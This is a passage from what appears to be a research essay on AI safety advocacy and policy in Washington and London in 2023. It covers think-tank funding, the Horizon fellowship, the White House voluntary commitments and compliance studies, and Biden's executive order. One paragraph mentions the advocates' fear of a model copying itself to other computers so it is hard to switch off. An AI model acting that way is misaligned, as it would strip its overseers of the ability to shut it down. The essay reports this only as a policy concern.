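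All three recipients told Politico that they were independent. Tessa Baker, CSET's spokesperson, said that the centre had "complete and independent discretion" over its research and recommendations, and that some of its researchers concentrated on AI's present harms. CNAS said that it took no institutional positions and had many donors. Jeffrey Hiday, RAND's spokesman, said that strict guidelines prevented any funder from influencing its analysis. CSET was the most dependent on Open Philanthropy, which funded it "almost entirely", according to Politico. The only other large gift recorded here was much smaller, at $3 million for work on AI and cybersecurity in March 2022, according to the Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University*.

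These assurances are about interference with findings, but a funder that wants more attention to catastrophic risk can encourage it without interfering, by funding people who already worry about that risk.

### Officials who moved between government and think tanks

Jason Matheny, CSET's first director, already had a strong reputation in Washington. He had run the research agency of the American intelligence services, and he sat on a national commission on AI that Congress created in 2018. Before making the grant, Open Philanthropy asked defence and intelligence leaders about him and concluded that they respected him. It also noted that he shared its interest in doing as much good as possible with limited money. Politico called him a "luminary" of effective altruism.

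Matheny is a difficult case for political opportunity theory. His outlook was close to the movement's, but his standing came from a career in intelligence rather than from the movement's money.

In 2021 Matheny left CSET for the White House, where he oversaw policy on technology and national security for the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. He then became head of RAND. Jeff Alstott, whom Politico described as a well-known effective altruist, worked with him in the White House and also moved to RAND. Ben Buchanan, a cybersecurity scholar on CSET's founding team, later became the White House's special adviser on AI.

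Open Philanthropy wrote in 2019 that it would need to reconsider its support for CSET if Matheny left, but it gave the centre another $38.9 million in the year he did. Its confidence in him personally still mattered a lot at RAND, where it let him decide how to spend its gifts. He used the April 2023 gift for a research fund and a programme that trained people in technology policy, so RAND became a second route into policy work alongside the foundation's own fellowship.

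People who shared the advocates' concerns had worked at a senior level in Biden's White House before ChatGPT existed. The administration had hired Matheny for his knowledge of technology and security, and nothing in the record suggests that advocates had to lobby for his appointment. By the spring of 2023, he and Alstott were advising from outside. Their former colleagues could easily consult them, and RAND later helped draft Biden's executive order. But both men had been familiar figures for some time, so their presence alone can't explain why the president became interested in AI that year.

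### Alstott's licensing proposal

On 19 April 2023 Alstott emailed a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations that the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar set up. Alstott wanted Congress to "constrain the proliferation" of the most advanced models by requiring companies to get the government's permission to work on them. He wrote that he had already shared the plan with about "40 Hill staffers of both parties".

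Alstott said in the email that the document was "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to keep it and his name off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email's contents to Politico. Hiday said Alstott wanted the plan kept private because it was unfinished.

The email is unusually good evidence of an attempt to shape legislation because it dates from the time and contains a specific measure that few voters were demanding. It also predates the public debate on licensing, which had not properly begun: Sam Altman of OpenAI did not testify to the Senate until 16 May. However, the figure of 40 staffers is Alstott's own, and Politico did not identify any who used the plan.

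Others then argued publicly for licensing. Matheny recommended it to the House Science Committee and in the *Washington Post*, and Altman urged Congress to adopt it. In September Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a legislative framework that included licences. They could have taken the idea from any of these people or from their own staff. That month Alstott warned a Senate subcommittee about existential risks from AI, especially those involving biological weapons. Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

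The advocates' best-documented proposal, for licensing, reached many of the right people and may have helped produce a senators' framework, but Congress never enacted a licensing law. This makes it harder to argue that well-placed allies were enough to get a measure adopted.

### The Horizon fellowship

Open Philanthropy also paid for people to work inside government offices. The idea came from Remco Zwetsloot, a political scientist who helped hire CSET's staff in 2019. He recalled in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that some applicants knew a great deal about AI but had never worked in policy. Hiring them was risky, and it was often easier to teach someone with policy experience the basics of the technology. He tried to find other openings for the technical applicants, but there were few programmes to send them to.

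Open Philanthropy agreed to run a trial fellowship with Zwetsloot in charge. In January 2022 it committed $2,869,940 to the first class of 15 fellows. The programme then became a separate non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service.

Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship*, an invitation to apply for the 2023 class, describes how an engineer or biologist could end up on a senator's staff:

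1. Applicants with expertise in AI or biosecurity sent in essays and a CV. Those bound for a government office needed several years of professional experience, though not in policy.
2. Successful applicants took a course on how government works and how to write for policymakers. For most, it lasted ten weeks part-time. Those bound for Congress had three weeks of full-time training in Washington.
3. The programme coached them for interviews and introduced them to hiring managers. The host office decided whether to take them, and anyone who failed to find a place in time had to leave the programme.
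4. Fellows then worked full-time for their host for up to two years. Most received $105,000 a year, and junior fellows at think tanks received $70,000, with a further $15,000 for health care.

An office that took a fellow gained a specialist without paying the salary. According to Politico, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets a non-profit pay people who work in federal agencies or on Capitol Hill. Congress designed the Act mainly for staff exchanges between federal agencies and outside bodies, so it applies more clearly to the agency placements than to those in senators' offices.

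The arrangement appealed to offices because they had few experts of their own. Founders Pledge, which recommends Horizon to donors, says in *Horizon Institute for Public Service* that fewer than 1 per cent of people who complete a doctorate in AI enter government. Zwetsloot told Politico that offices needed permanent specialists, partly to avoid being "overpowered by corporate lobbying", and that he hoped fellowships would one day be unnecessary.

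Ten of the first 15 fellows went to think tanks. Two went to Congress, one of them to the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, and three to federal departments or agencies. Some did work unrelated to AI. One fellow at the Department of Health and Human Services helped run the government's supply of free COVID tests and masks.

The programme's reach in Congress had grown by October 2023. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, had asked Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young to work with him on AI legislation. Politico found that each of the three had a Horizon fellow on his staff, though Young's specialised in biosecurity. Blumenthal's fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other current or former fellows worked for the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee, and in the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security.

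It is less clear what the fellows did in the congressional offices. The invitation to applicants said that congressional fellows would help with "drafting legislation" and teaching members of Congress about technology. Photographs showed two fellows at a closed meeting of senators and technology executives in September. Blumenthal's office would not say whether his fellow worked on the licensing plan, but said the senator made his own decisions. Heinrich's office said much the same and added that senior staff always supervised the fellow. Young's office said his fellow had "limited involvement in AI policymaking". The Senate Commerce Committee's fellow worked mostly on a law about semiconductors and research, and the committee had liked the work enough to hire the fellow permanently.

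Any influence fellows had on their senators would do little to explain the results of 2023, because the voluntary commitments and the executive order came from the White House. Politico did not report any Horizon fellow working there. The fellows in federal departments were closer to those decisions, but nobody has shown that they worked on either document.

### The conflict-of-interest dispute

Some of the critics Politico interviewed thought that a foundation with policy aims should not pay for congressional staff, while others objected to the aims themselves.

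Tim Stretton, who works on congressional oversight at the Project On Government Oversight, said fellows should not work on subjects in which their funder has a policy interest or write laws that might benefit their backers. He described the Horizon placements as the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress". David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought the fellowship obscured the fellows' ties to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism and AI companies. He wanted "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from".

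Zwetsloot replied that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals". He said it did not test applicants' beliefs about long-term risk or send fellows to particular offices, and that its fellows disagreed about existential danger. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, said the foundation "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement", even while the programme was still part of it.

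The fellowship's own documents support some of this. Host offices chose their fellows, and a 2022 document said that the programme valued "ideological diversity" and required no particular worldview, but would consider candidates who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in global catastrophic risks. According to the invitation for the 2023 class, the programme also sought people with an interest or expertise in the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology, and any extension required agreement between the fellow, the host and Open Philanthropy. The programme therefore appears to have selected for an interest in these subjects without testing for particular beliefs. The documents also gave Open Philanthropy a larger role than Levine suggested, though Zwetsloot may have run the programme independently in practice.

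The charge of secrecy is weaker, because Politico found some fellows' backgrounds on Horizon's own website, and Open Philanthropy's grant page lists all 15 members of the first class with their hosts. A lawmaker could find out who paid a fellow, although few would have known to look.

Stretton's phrase about industry staffers was based on Open Philanthropy's links with AI companies. The foundation had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Luke Muehlhauser, who led the foundation's AI policy work and had investigated the CSET grant, sat on Anthropic's board. Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president. Levine said that the OpenAI money was a grant for safety work and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from his investment into philanthropy. Open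 Philanthropy publishes a summary of its conflict-of-interest policy, which covers how staff disclose conflicts and recommend grants.

None of this shows that anyone acted for money, and the foundation was already funding CNAS and CSET before Anthropic existed. The links still gave outsiders reason to worry. Stretton's stricter rule would apply even without those links, because Open Philanthropy openly wanted policymakers to take catastrophic risk seriously. The rule would also cover many other fellowships, since donors usually fund subjects they have opinions about.

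Zwetsloot and Levine pointed to two such programmes, TechCongress and the fellowships of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. TechCongress said in *Announcing our June 2023 Fellows' Placements* (2023) that it would place 24 technologists in Congress that year, so Horizon was neither alone nor obviously the largest. But these programmes are not entirely separate from Horizon, which has given $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to the association, according to Impala's grant listing, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*.

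The critics of the foundation's aims came from a rival school that focuses on the harms of existing AI systems. Deborah Raji, a researcher at Berkeley, feared that talk of extinction would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a professor at Brown University, compared the network to one that the former Google executive Eric Schmidt had built by "planting various people in various places". Venkatasubramanian had co-written the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, so he was also defending his own approach to policy. Levine answered that many of the foundation's grantees in AI policy did not particularly share its concern about catastrophe. Hiday said that analysts could study catastrophic risks and other effects of AI at the same time.

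Raji and Venkatasubramanian believed their side was losing a contest for attention because it had less money. In late September, civil rights and consumer groups held their own briefing on Capitol Hill, which Senator Cory Booker attended. A critic quoted in Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* called the funding for AI fellows and staff "overwhelmingly lopsided". The sums support that description, but they don't show that lawmakers would otherwise have acted on bias or privacy.

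The claim became stronger as others repeated it. Lazzaro (2023) wrote in Fortune that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence" and that the fellows were "directly influencing AI policy". Politico had documented who paid the fellows and where they worked, and had quoted people who suspected influence, but it had not traced any provision of a bill to a fellow.

### Disclosures since 2023

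Zwetsloot did not tell Politico what share of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. In November 2023 he told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the foundation had made grants to help Horizon launch, that Horizon now had to raise money from many sources, and that Horizon refused donors who wanted to influence specific policies. The magazine named two other supporters, one of them the Maurice Amado Foundation.

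Later records suggest that these other donors contributed very little. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a listing of Horizon's donors, shows $11.8 million from Good Ventures in 2023 and $10,000 from the Amado foundation. The Good Ventures money made up about 99 per cent of the gifts listed for that year and was more than four times what Horizon spent in its first year of independence. Such listings can miss gifts from individuals, but the gap is too wide for those to change the proportions much. Horizon still relied on the same couple's fortune, even if it made its own decisions.

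The Horizon Institute for Public Service said in a job notice from early 2026 that it had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022, some of them in the White House, and was preparing another 35, its largest class so far. When the total was just over 50, Founders Pledge reported that everyone who had finished the fellowship had stayed in policy or public service. If that is still true, the fellowship's main effect may be on who fills such jobs over the next decade, an effect that would have made little difference in 2023.

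Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, no longer runs its own fellowship, but it kept funding the think tanks after the publicity of 2023. RAND received $2.5 million in April 2024, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)*. Open Philanthropy later gave $6 million for RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* records another $2.5 million in May 2025, part of it for a new centre on China. Good Ventures also reports a further $8.3 million for CNAS over three years.

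### Think tanks and secondments in London

British advocates had less money than American ones but worked closer to decision-makers. Politico's September investigation concentrated on two think tanks, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Former civil servants had set up the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, and its main funder was the Survival and Flourishing Fund of Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype. GovAI had developed in Oxford. Its head of policy, Markus Anderljung, had been a specialist adviser to the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the government's work.

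The civil service lacked staff who had thought about advanced AI for years, and both think tanks could offer them. One way was a secondment, a temporary government posting that lets someone keep their existing job. In August 2023 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience reported that its head of AI policy, Jess Whittlestone, was arranging to spend one day a week at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until the Bletchley summit, and was informally advising several of its teams in the meantime. Nitarshan Rajkumar, a doctoral student whose supervisor had a $1 million grant from Open Philanthropy, had been advising the department on AI policy since April.

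In July the two think tanks published a paper on regulating frontier AI, written with academics and with staff of OpenAI, DeepMind and Microsoft. It explored measures including licences for the most powerful models. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience said in a memo that it presented the paper at No. 10 Downing Street to the prime minister's special advisers on AI and to senior officials from the technology department.

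This meeting is the clearest documented case of advocates putting a written proposal to a leader's close staff. In September the government announced that its summit would deal with frontier AI, the category the paper had used, but it did not adopt licensing, the paper's most controversial proposal. The paper cannot account for Sunak's acknowledgement of "existential threats" in May or his announcement of the summit in June, because it appeared after both.

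Matt Clifford had more formal authority than anyone at the think tanks. He chaired the government's research funding agency, ARIA, advised the Taskforce and represented Sunak in preparing the summit. At an effective altruism conference in London in June, he encouraged people who cared about AI safety to "join or be seconded into government". He said there was a "huge gap of knowledge and context on both sides", and that most people in policy did not know arguments familiar to nearly everyone in the room. He also warned that stressing apocalyptic risks was usually a poor way to persuade officials.

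A government spokesperson told Politico that Clifford was "not part of the core Effective Altruism movement". If so, he fits the theory's idea of an elite ally better than Matheny does. But he was also on the government team that was inviting advocates in, so his speech is evidence for executive openness as well as for elite allies, and can't show which mattered more. The speech also came after Sunak had met the AI executives in May, so it probably helped to staff a policy he had already chosen.

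British critics also worried about independence. Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, said that there had "definitely been a push" to move people from such bodies into policymaking jobs. He had advised against it because he thought nobody would trust the researchers to be impartial if they were so close to those they wanted to regulate. His criticism carries some weight because he worked in the field, not a rival one. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, thought that the focus on existential risk drew attention away from harms already happening. GovAI's founder, Allan Dafoe, worked at DeepMind and still chaired the think tank's advisory board. GovAI would not comment to Politico, but it said on its website that such dual roles required "careful attention to conflicts of interest".

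Whittlestone said she shared the concern about companies dominating the debate and had argued for more independent experts at the summit. Levine said many of Open Philanthropy's grantees supported strong regulation over the industry's objections. The government disputed that effective altruism had influenced its policy and said it had consulted a broad range of people. It did not deny the postings or the meeting at No. 10.

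Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who calls himself an effective altruist, told Politico that think tanks concerned with existential risk had lobbied the British government for years, on pandemics and nuclear weapons as well as AI. Ministers were now more receptive, but he was "not sure we've gotten any better at it" and thought the reason was that the world had become more dangerous. As an advocate under press scrutiny, Belfield had reason to play down his side's influence, but the dates support him. The think tanks, their funders and several of their contacts in government were in place by 2022, when ministers were paying them much less attention.

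## The White House voluntary commitments of July 2023

The first result in Washington of the new attention to AI was a list of eight commitments that seven AI companies made at the White House on 21 July 2023. Officials and executives negotiated the list in the eleven weeks after Vice President Harris's meeting on 4 May. The president's staff were plainly willing to act, but they could include only what the companies would accept.

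### From the May meeting to the July text

Harris brought nine senior officials to the May meeting, according to the account the White House (2023) published that day. They included Jeff Zients, the president's chief of staff, Jake Sullivan, his national security adviser, and Arati Prabhakar, his science adviser. The four chief executives were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. They and the officials discussed how open companies should be about their systems, how to check that the systems were safe, and how to protect them from attackers. The executives agreed only to keep talking to the administration.

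When Biden dropped in on the meeting, he told the CEOs he hoped they could "educate us as to what you think is most needed to protect society", according to MeriTalk's *White House Convenes Tech CEOs, Scolds on AI Responsibility*. Harris (2023) was sterner in *Statement by the Vice President After Meeting with CEOs*. She wrote that companies had a legal and moral duty to make their products safe, that the administration might propose new regulations, and that she expected "follow up in the weeks to come".

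Ben Buchanan, formerly of CSET, became Biden's special adviser on AI in June 2023. In Washington AI Network's *Exclusive Interview* (2024), he said that Biden and Harris had invited the executives "to talk about the need for voluntary commitments", and that officials then worked on the commitments with the companies, which "came back in July" with the result. Neither the official account of the May meeting nor Harris's statement mentions voluntary commitments, so Buchanan may have given the meeting a clearer purpose in hindsight. But all three subjects discussed in May reappeared in the July list, which supports his claim that the meeting led to the commitments.

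Officials also discussed the commitments with 20 foreign governments and held a second meeting with the companies, at the companies' request, on cybersecurity, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The American Presidency Project's *Readout of Vice President Harris's Meeting* (2023) records that Harris met consumer, labour and civil rights leaders in mid-July, but by then the announcement was about a week away. None of these accounts names an AI safety organisation. The advocates' concerns could still reach the White House through officials such as Buchanan and through Altman and Amodei, who had both signed the extinction statement.

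Amazon, Inflection and Meta joined the original four companies on 21 July. The executives listed as attending in *White House, Tech Leaders Agree on Safe AI Practices* (Yao, 2023) include only one of the four chief executives from the May meeting, Amodei. Nick Clegg represented Meta. None of Meta's leaders had signed the extinction statement, so a company could evidently accept the commitments without sharing the advocates' view of the danger.

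Eight more companies signed on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple followed in July 2024.

### What the companies promised

The full list is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Red-teaming means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or do harm. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's permission. In the table, "in scope" refers to a limit on which models the commitments covered.

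| Commitment | What the companies promised | Systems covered | What would break the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | To test models themselves and with independent experts, paying attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, control of physical systems, self-replication and bias | Major public releases of models in scope | Releasing such a model without both kinds of testing |
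| 2. Sharing information | To set up or join a forum for common safety standards, where members can exchange news of dangerous capabilities | No particular models | Belonging to no forum, though a member that shared nothing might still comply |
| 3. Protecting weights | To store weights securely, limit access to staff who need it and watch for insider threats | Unreleased weights of models in scope | Giving access to staff who don't need it, or having no programme against insider threats |
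| 4. Outside reports of flaws | To reward outsiders who find weaknesses | Systems in scope | Offering no bounty, contest or prize that covers AI |
| 5. Marking AI content | To develop watermarks or records of origin for sound and images, and tools for checking them | Public systems in scope that come out after the marking system is ready | Releasing such a system without marks, though the companies had no deadline for developing them |
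| 6. Public reporting | To publish safety tests, limitations, suitable uses and effects on fairness | Significant public releases of models in scope | Releasing such a model without a report |
| 7. Research on social risks | To empower safety teams, advance safety research and privacy, and protect children | No particular models | Little short of doing no such work |
| 8. Public benefit | To support AI research on problems such as cancer and climate change, and public education about AI | No particular models | Little short of doing no such work |

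The first of the eight commitments was to test models, but none required a company to withhold a model that did badly. A company that found its model could help someone build a weapon would have met the first commitment by running the test. It would then have had to report the result, but only as far as it could responsibly publish it. The White House's introduction said that companies had a duty to make products safe before release, but the commitments did not make meeting that duty a condition of release.

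The companies also did not specify who the independent testers would be. Michigan Public's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (2023) mentions one example, a public test at the DEF CON hacking convention in August. Google and OpenAI agreed to submit systems to it.

The July commitments about particular models covered only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. Every system already on sale was therefore exempt, and CNAS (2023) pointed out that any new model that only equalled GPT-4 was exempt too. A company well behind OpenAI could have released several new models without these commitments applying to any of them.

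The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), closed this gap by comparing each new model with the same company's previous best. It also loosened other terms, so that companies had to give attention to the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and their contracts could limit what they shared. Neither version records who asked for the changes.

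### Whose concerns the list reflected

The first three promises come closest to the advocates' agenda. The Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement, strongly supported the commitments in *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety*, highlighting red-teaming for biological, cyber and self-replication risks and information sharing about dangerous capabilities. CNAS approved of the focus on models beyond the frontier and noted that two of its people had helped write a recent paper on regulating them.

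The inclusion of self-replication is the best evidence of the advocates' influence. A model that copies itself to other computers would be hard to switch off, a particular fear of the advocates that few voters or civil rights groups were raising. The other overlaps with the advocates' concerns are weaker evidence, because national security officials had worried about biological weapons and hacking long before ChatGPT, and the companies had commercial reasons to guard their weights, which the list described as "core intellectual property". Nothing published so far shows who drafted any of the eight promises.

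The promises on bias and privacy built on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and addressed the civil rights groups' concerns. Buchanan said the public reports were "a big idea that came out of civil society". Watermarking dealt mainly with fraud and fake images, a much more common worry than extinction, although the pause letter had also asked for watermarking.

The companies did not agree to the advocates' more demanding proposals, such as a pause, legal liability or government tracking of large computing clusters, or to the licences that Alstott and Altman had proposed that spring. The commitments included the advocates' ideas where security officials already shared them and the companies could accept them without giving up much.

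### Why the White House settled for promises

The White House sought voluntary commitments partly because they were faster. Buchanan recalled that Zients and others had said "very early on" that the government would be "left in the dust" if it worked on AI at its usual pace. A law would have had to pass a divided Congress, and even an executive order took until the end of October. Zients told NPR in July that "we do need legislation", so he did not regard the promises as a substitute for it.

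Buchanan said in 2024 that the administration also lacked the legal power to make companies publish information about their training data or make their AI systems more secure. Voluntary commitments did not require that power, and a company that had agreed to a rule was unlikely to challenge it in court. Tech Policy Press' *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer* counted this among their advantages.

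Officials needed the companies' knowledge as well as their consent, so Biden's request that the executives "educate us" was more than politeness. In *International AI Policy* (2024), CSIS's transcript of a public event, Buchanan contrasted AI with nuclear weapons, space flight and the early internet. He said the Defense Department had paid for much of that earlier work, so the government understood it and could influence it. Private companies had paid for modern AI, and the government had "very little control over what companies put out".

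The commitments are good evidence of openness in the executive branch, since the president's closest staff took up the subject themselves and got a result within three months. But the staff gave access to the companies first, and because the commitments were voluntary, each company could refuse any promise it didn't want to make. Openness can explain why the White House acted so soon, while the content of the commitments depended at least as much on what the companies would accept.

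### The objection that the promises bound no one

Critics immediately objected that the companies faced no penalty for breaking the commitments. Tech Brew's *The problem with Big Tech’s voluntary AI safety commitments* (2023) reported that experts thought the agreement lacked enforcement power. Zients said the government would use "every lever" to enforce it, but NPR found no clear plan for doing so. *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines* added that the companies may already have been following most of the terms.

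Others disliked the companies' role. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Emory University, told NPR that corporate leaders should join the conversation but "should not be leading" it. Victor Menaldo, a political economist at the University of Washington, thought established companies would "game" such agreements at the expense of newcomers. His concern applies more to licensing than to these commitments, which placed no obligations on companies that had not signed.

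The administration replied that the promises were "only a first step" and set a minimum on which it could build. The companies said they intended to keep the promises until regulations on the same issues came into force. Buchanan argued that the promises had already changed what the public could see, because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic published long reports on their testing whenever they released a major system. The October executive order then required developers of the most powerful models to give the government more detailed test results. A Brown University scholar, quoted in VentureBeat's *White House got AI firms to agree to voluntary safeguards*, thought even voluntary efforts taught companies how to organise themselves for oversight.

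The reply has some merit because the public could hold a company to a published promise, but only if people could tell whether the company had kept it.

### How well the companies complied

The first checks on compliance came after a year. *MIT Technology Review* questioned the seven original signatories, and all but Inflection answered. The Benton Institute's summary, *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago*, reported progress on red-teaming and watermarks but said it was unclear what the commitments had changed. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* called compliance "patchy".

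In a later, more systematic study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used the wording of the eight commitments to divide them into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers independently scored all 16 signatories on every indicator. They agreed in 76 per cent of cases, and the whole team settled the rest.

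The average score was 52 per cent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft shared the highest score of 83 per cent, followed by Google with 80, and Apple came last with 13. The results for individual promises varied even more:

- **Watermarking** had the highest average, at 92 per cent, but many companies earned full marks because they made no audio or image models. The seven that did make them averaged 84 per cent.
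- **Rewards for outside reports of flaws** averaged 34 per cent, and eight companies scored nothing.
- **Protection of weights** came last, at 17 per cent. Eleven companies scored nothing, and only Anthropic published evidence of a programme against insider threats.

Only Anthropic and OpenAI showed that they had red-teamed for all the listed risks, and only they earned the point for sharing information with government. Compliance was therefore weak on several of the promises the advocates cared about most.

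A low score does not prove that a company broke its promise. The companies had agreed to publish what they did only under the sixth commitment, and they had good reason to keep security measures secret. Some barely developed models, so they had few weights to protect. A high score could also overstate what a company had done. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with two child safety organisations, although encryption on its platform prevents the detection of some abuse. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step because the White House had never said how much was enough.

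The scores also cannot show that the promises changed the companies' behaviour, because nobody had scored the companies beforehand. The first seven signatories scored higher than those that joined in September, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's businesses suited the commitments better from the start. That supports the critics who said the companies had promised what they were already doing.

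In early 2025, after Biden left office, Anthropic removed the commitments from its online transparency hub without announcing it. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, noticed the change, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reported that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the company still intended to honour them. Under the July text, no one had the power to stop such a removal or demand an explanation.

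No one appears to have scored the 16 companies again by 2026. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) instead assessed how well several kinds of AI governance were designed. It rated voluntary commitments by AI companies, including later ones made in Seoul, as "failing" on four of six measures and "strained" on the other two, the weakest result in its sample. One of its criticisms is that the companies design the commitments and choose the tests of success themselves. That slightly overstates the companies' control in July 2023, when officials helped write the commitments but left the companies to judge their own compliance.

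## Biden's executive order of October 2023

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, three months after the first companies made their voluntary commitments. An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, but the president can use only powers that the Constitution or existing laws give him, and a later president can cancel it. Most of Biden's order directed agencies to write guidance and reports. A few paragraphs required companies to tell the government about their most powerful models, and these came closest to what AI safety advocates had been asking for.

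### How the White House prepared the order

Biden and Zients gave the work to Bruce Reed, a deputy chief of staff who had advised Democratic leaders since the 1990s. *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, a profile based on two interviews with him, describes his meeting that spring with Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist, and two colleagues from the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit Reed had helped set up. They told him that tools like ChatGPT would soon be able to instantly exploit holes in computer code and copy a voice from three seconds of speech. The meeting strengthened Reed's belief that the country had to prepare for AI's effect on "our ability to tell what's real and what's not".

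Reed already distrusted the big technology companies. While advising Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns on children's use of media, he had helped California legislators write a privacy law in 2018. Congress failed to pass a national privacy law in 2022, which encouraged the view that any action on technology would have to come from the White House. So when ChatGPT appeared, the official in charge had wanted to restrain the industry for years and expected little help from Congress, for reasons unrelated to the AI safety advocates.

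Reed chaired AI meetings scheduled three times a week, which Sullivan, Prabhakar and the economic adviser Lael Brainard regularly attended. Security officials worried about Russian and Chinese military uses of AI, while economic officials feared that other countries would copy American rules and stifle American companies. Reed said his job was "to lose sleep over both" present and future harms, and he thought he could deal with both.

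Ben Buchanan had the closest ties to the advocates' network of anyone known to have worked on the order. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reported that Jason Matheny, then working at the White House, had brought him there from CSET. Georgetown University kept paying Buchanan's salary and the government reimbursed it, so no foundation paid for his time there, whereas Horizon paid for its fellows' time. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". In a 2024 interview with Washington AI Network, he called another White House official, Elizabeth Kelly, "a key partner in the executive order". Nothing published shows which provisions either of them wrote.

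By 20 June officials were preparing executive orders and expected to release them over the summer, according to press reports collected by the American Presidency Project. The decision to use the president's powers therefore came before the companies' July commitments.

### Biden's curiosity and alarm

In April 2023 Prabhakar showed Biden how ChatGPT worked. According to NBC News' *Biden quietly tapped Obama to help shape his AI strategy*, the chatbot summarised a Supreme Court case between New Jersey and Delaware for a first grader, then for a young lawyer, and finally as a Bruce Springsteen song. Prabhakar recalled in *Arati Prabhakar*, a magazine profile, that the president immediately asked how people would use it. Officials also showed him fake videos of himself and an AI-generated picture of his dog.

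*Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry to quickly* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) contains more such accounts. Biden discussed AI at two Cabinet meetings, and his science advisers discussed it at two of their own meetings. At Camp David he watched a *Mission: Impossible* film in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine. Reed, who watched it with him, said Biden "saw plenty more to worry about". Four days before the signing, a meeting to review the order was scheduled for half an hour but lasted 70 minutes, although Biden was also dealing with a mass shooting in Maine and the war between Israel and Hamas.

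There is little reason to doubt that Biden was interested in AI, although most of these stories come from aides who spoke in the week of the signing and wanted him to look engaged. Several outlets reported the April demonstration in similar detail, and it took place in the month when he first spoke publicly about whether AI was dangerous.

Biden's fears were closer to the public's than to the advocates'. Reed said voice cloning had alarmed Biden, who wanted to stop swindlers from imitating relatives in calls to older people. He therefore gave priority to labelling AI-made content. Reed said the White House worried about home-made biological weapons but was "just as worried about what scammers can do". At the signing, Biden also warned that AI could help people develop such weapons or carry out cyberattacks, endangering millions of lives. His interest explains why the order came quickly and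 covered so much, but not why it included technical rules on computing power.

### Obama and the groups the White House consulted

Biden discussed AI with Barack Obama in June and asked him to advise his staff. Over the following months, Obama kept in touch with Zients, Reed and Sullivan, and aides told NBC News that the two teams were in contact about a dozen times. The aides said it was the first time Biden had asked his former boss to help shape a major policy. Obama had been interested in AI since his second term, when his administration published a report on the future of AI.

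Landers and Barr (2023), in *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order*, reported that Obama also met AI executives and Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer. Their title goes further than the evidence, since the aides described advice and meetings but did not credit Obama with any provision. Officials were also already preparing executive orders the month he became involved.

Obama gave the project standing, as elite allies do in political opportunity theory, but he was not specifically an ally of the AI safety advocates. He urged executives to look beyond national security to bias, discrimination and the reliability of information. If he influenced the order's content, he probably made it broader.

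Labour and civil rights groups pushed in the same direction. Boak and O'Brien describe "significant pressure" from these Democratic allies. The American Civil Liberties Union was among the groups that met White House officials. In June Biden told civil society advocates at a San Francisco hotel to take as long as they needed. Late that summer Alexandra Reeve Givens, who leads the Center for Democracy & Technology, said she and her allies were trying to keep the administration focused on algorithmic bias. When the order came out, she said she was "thrilled" with its treatment of current problems.

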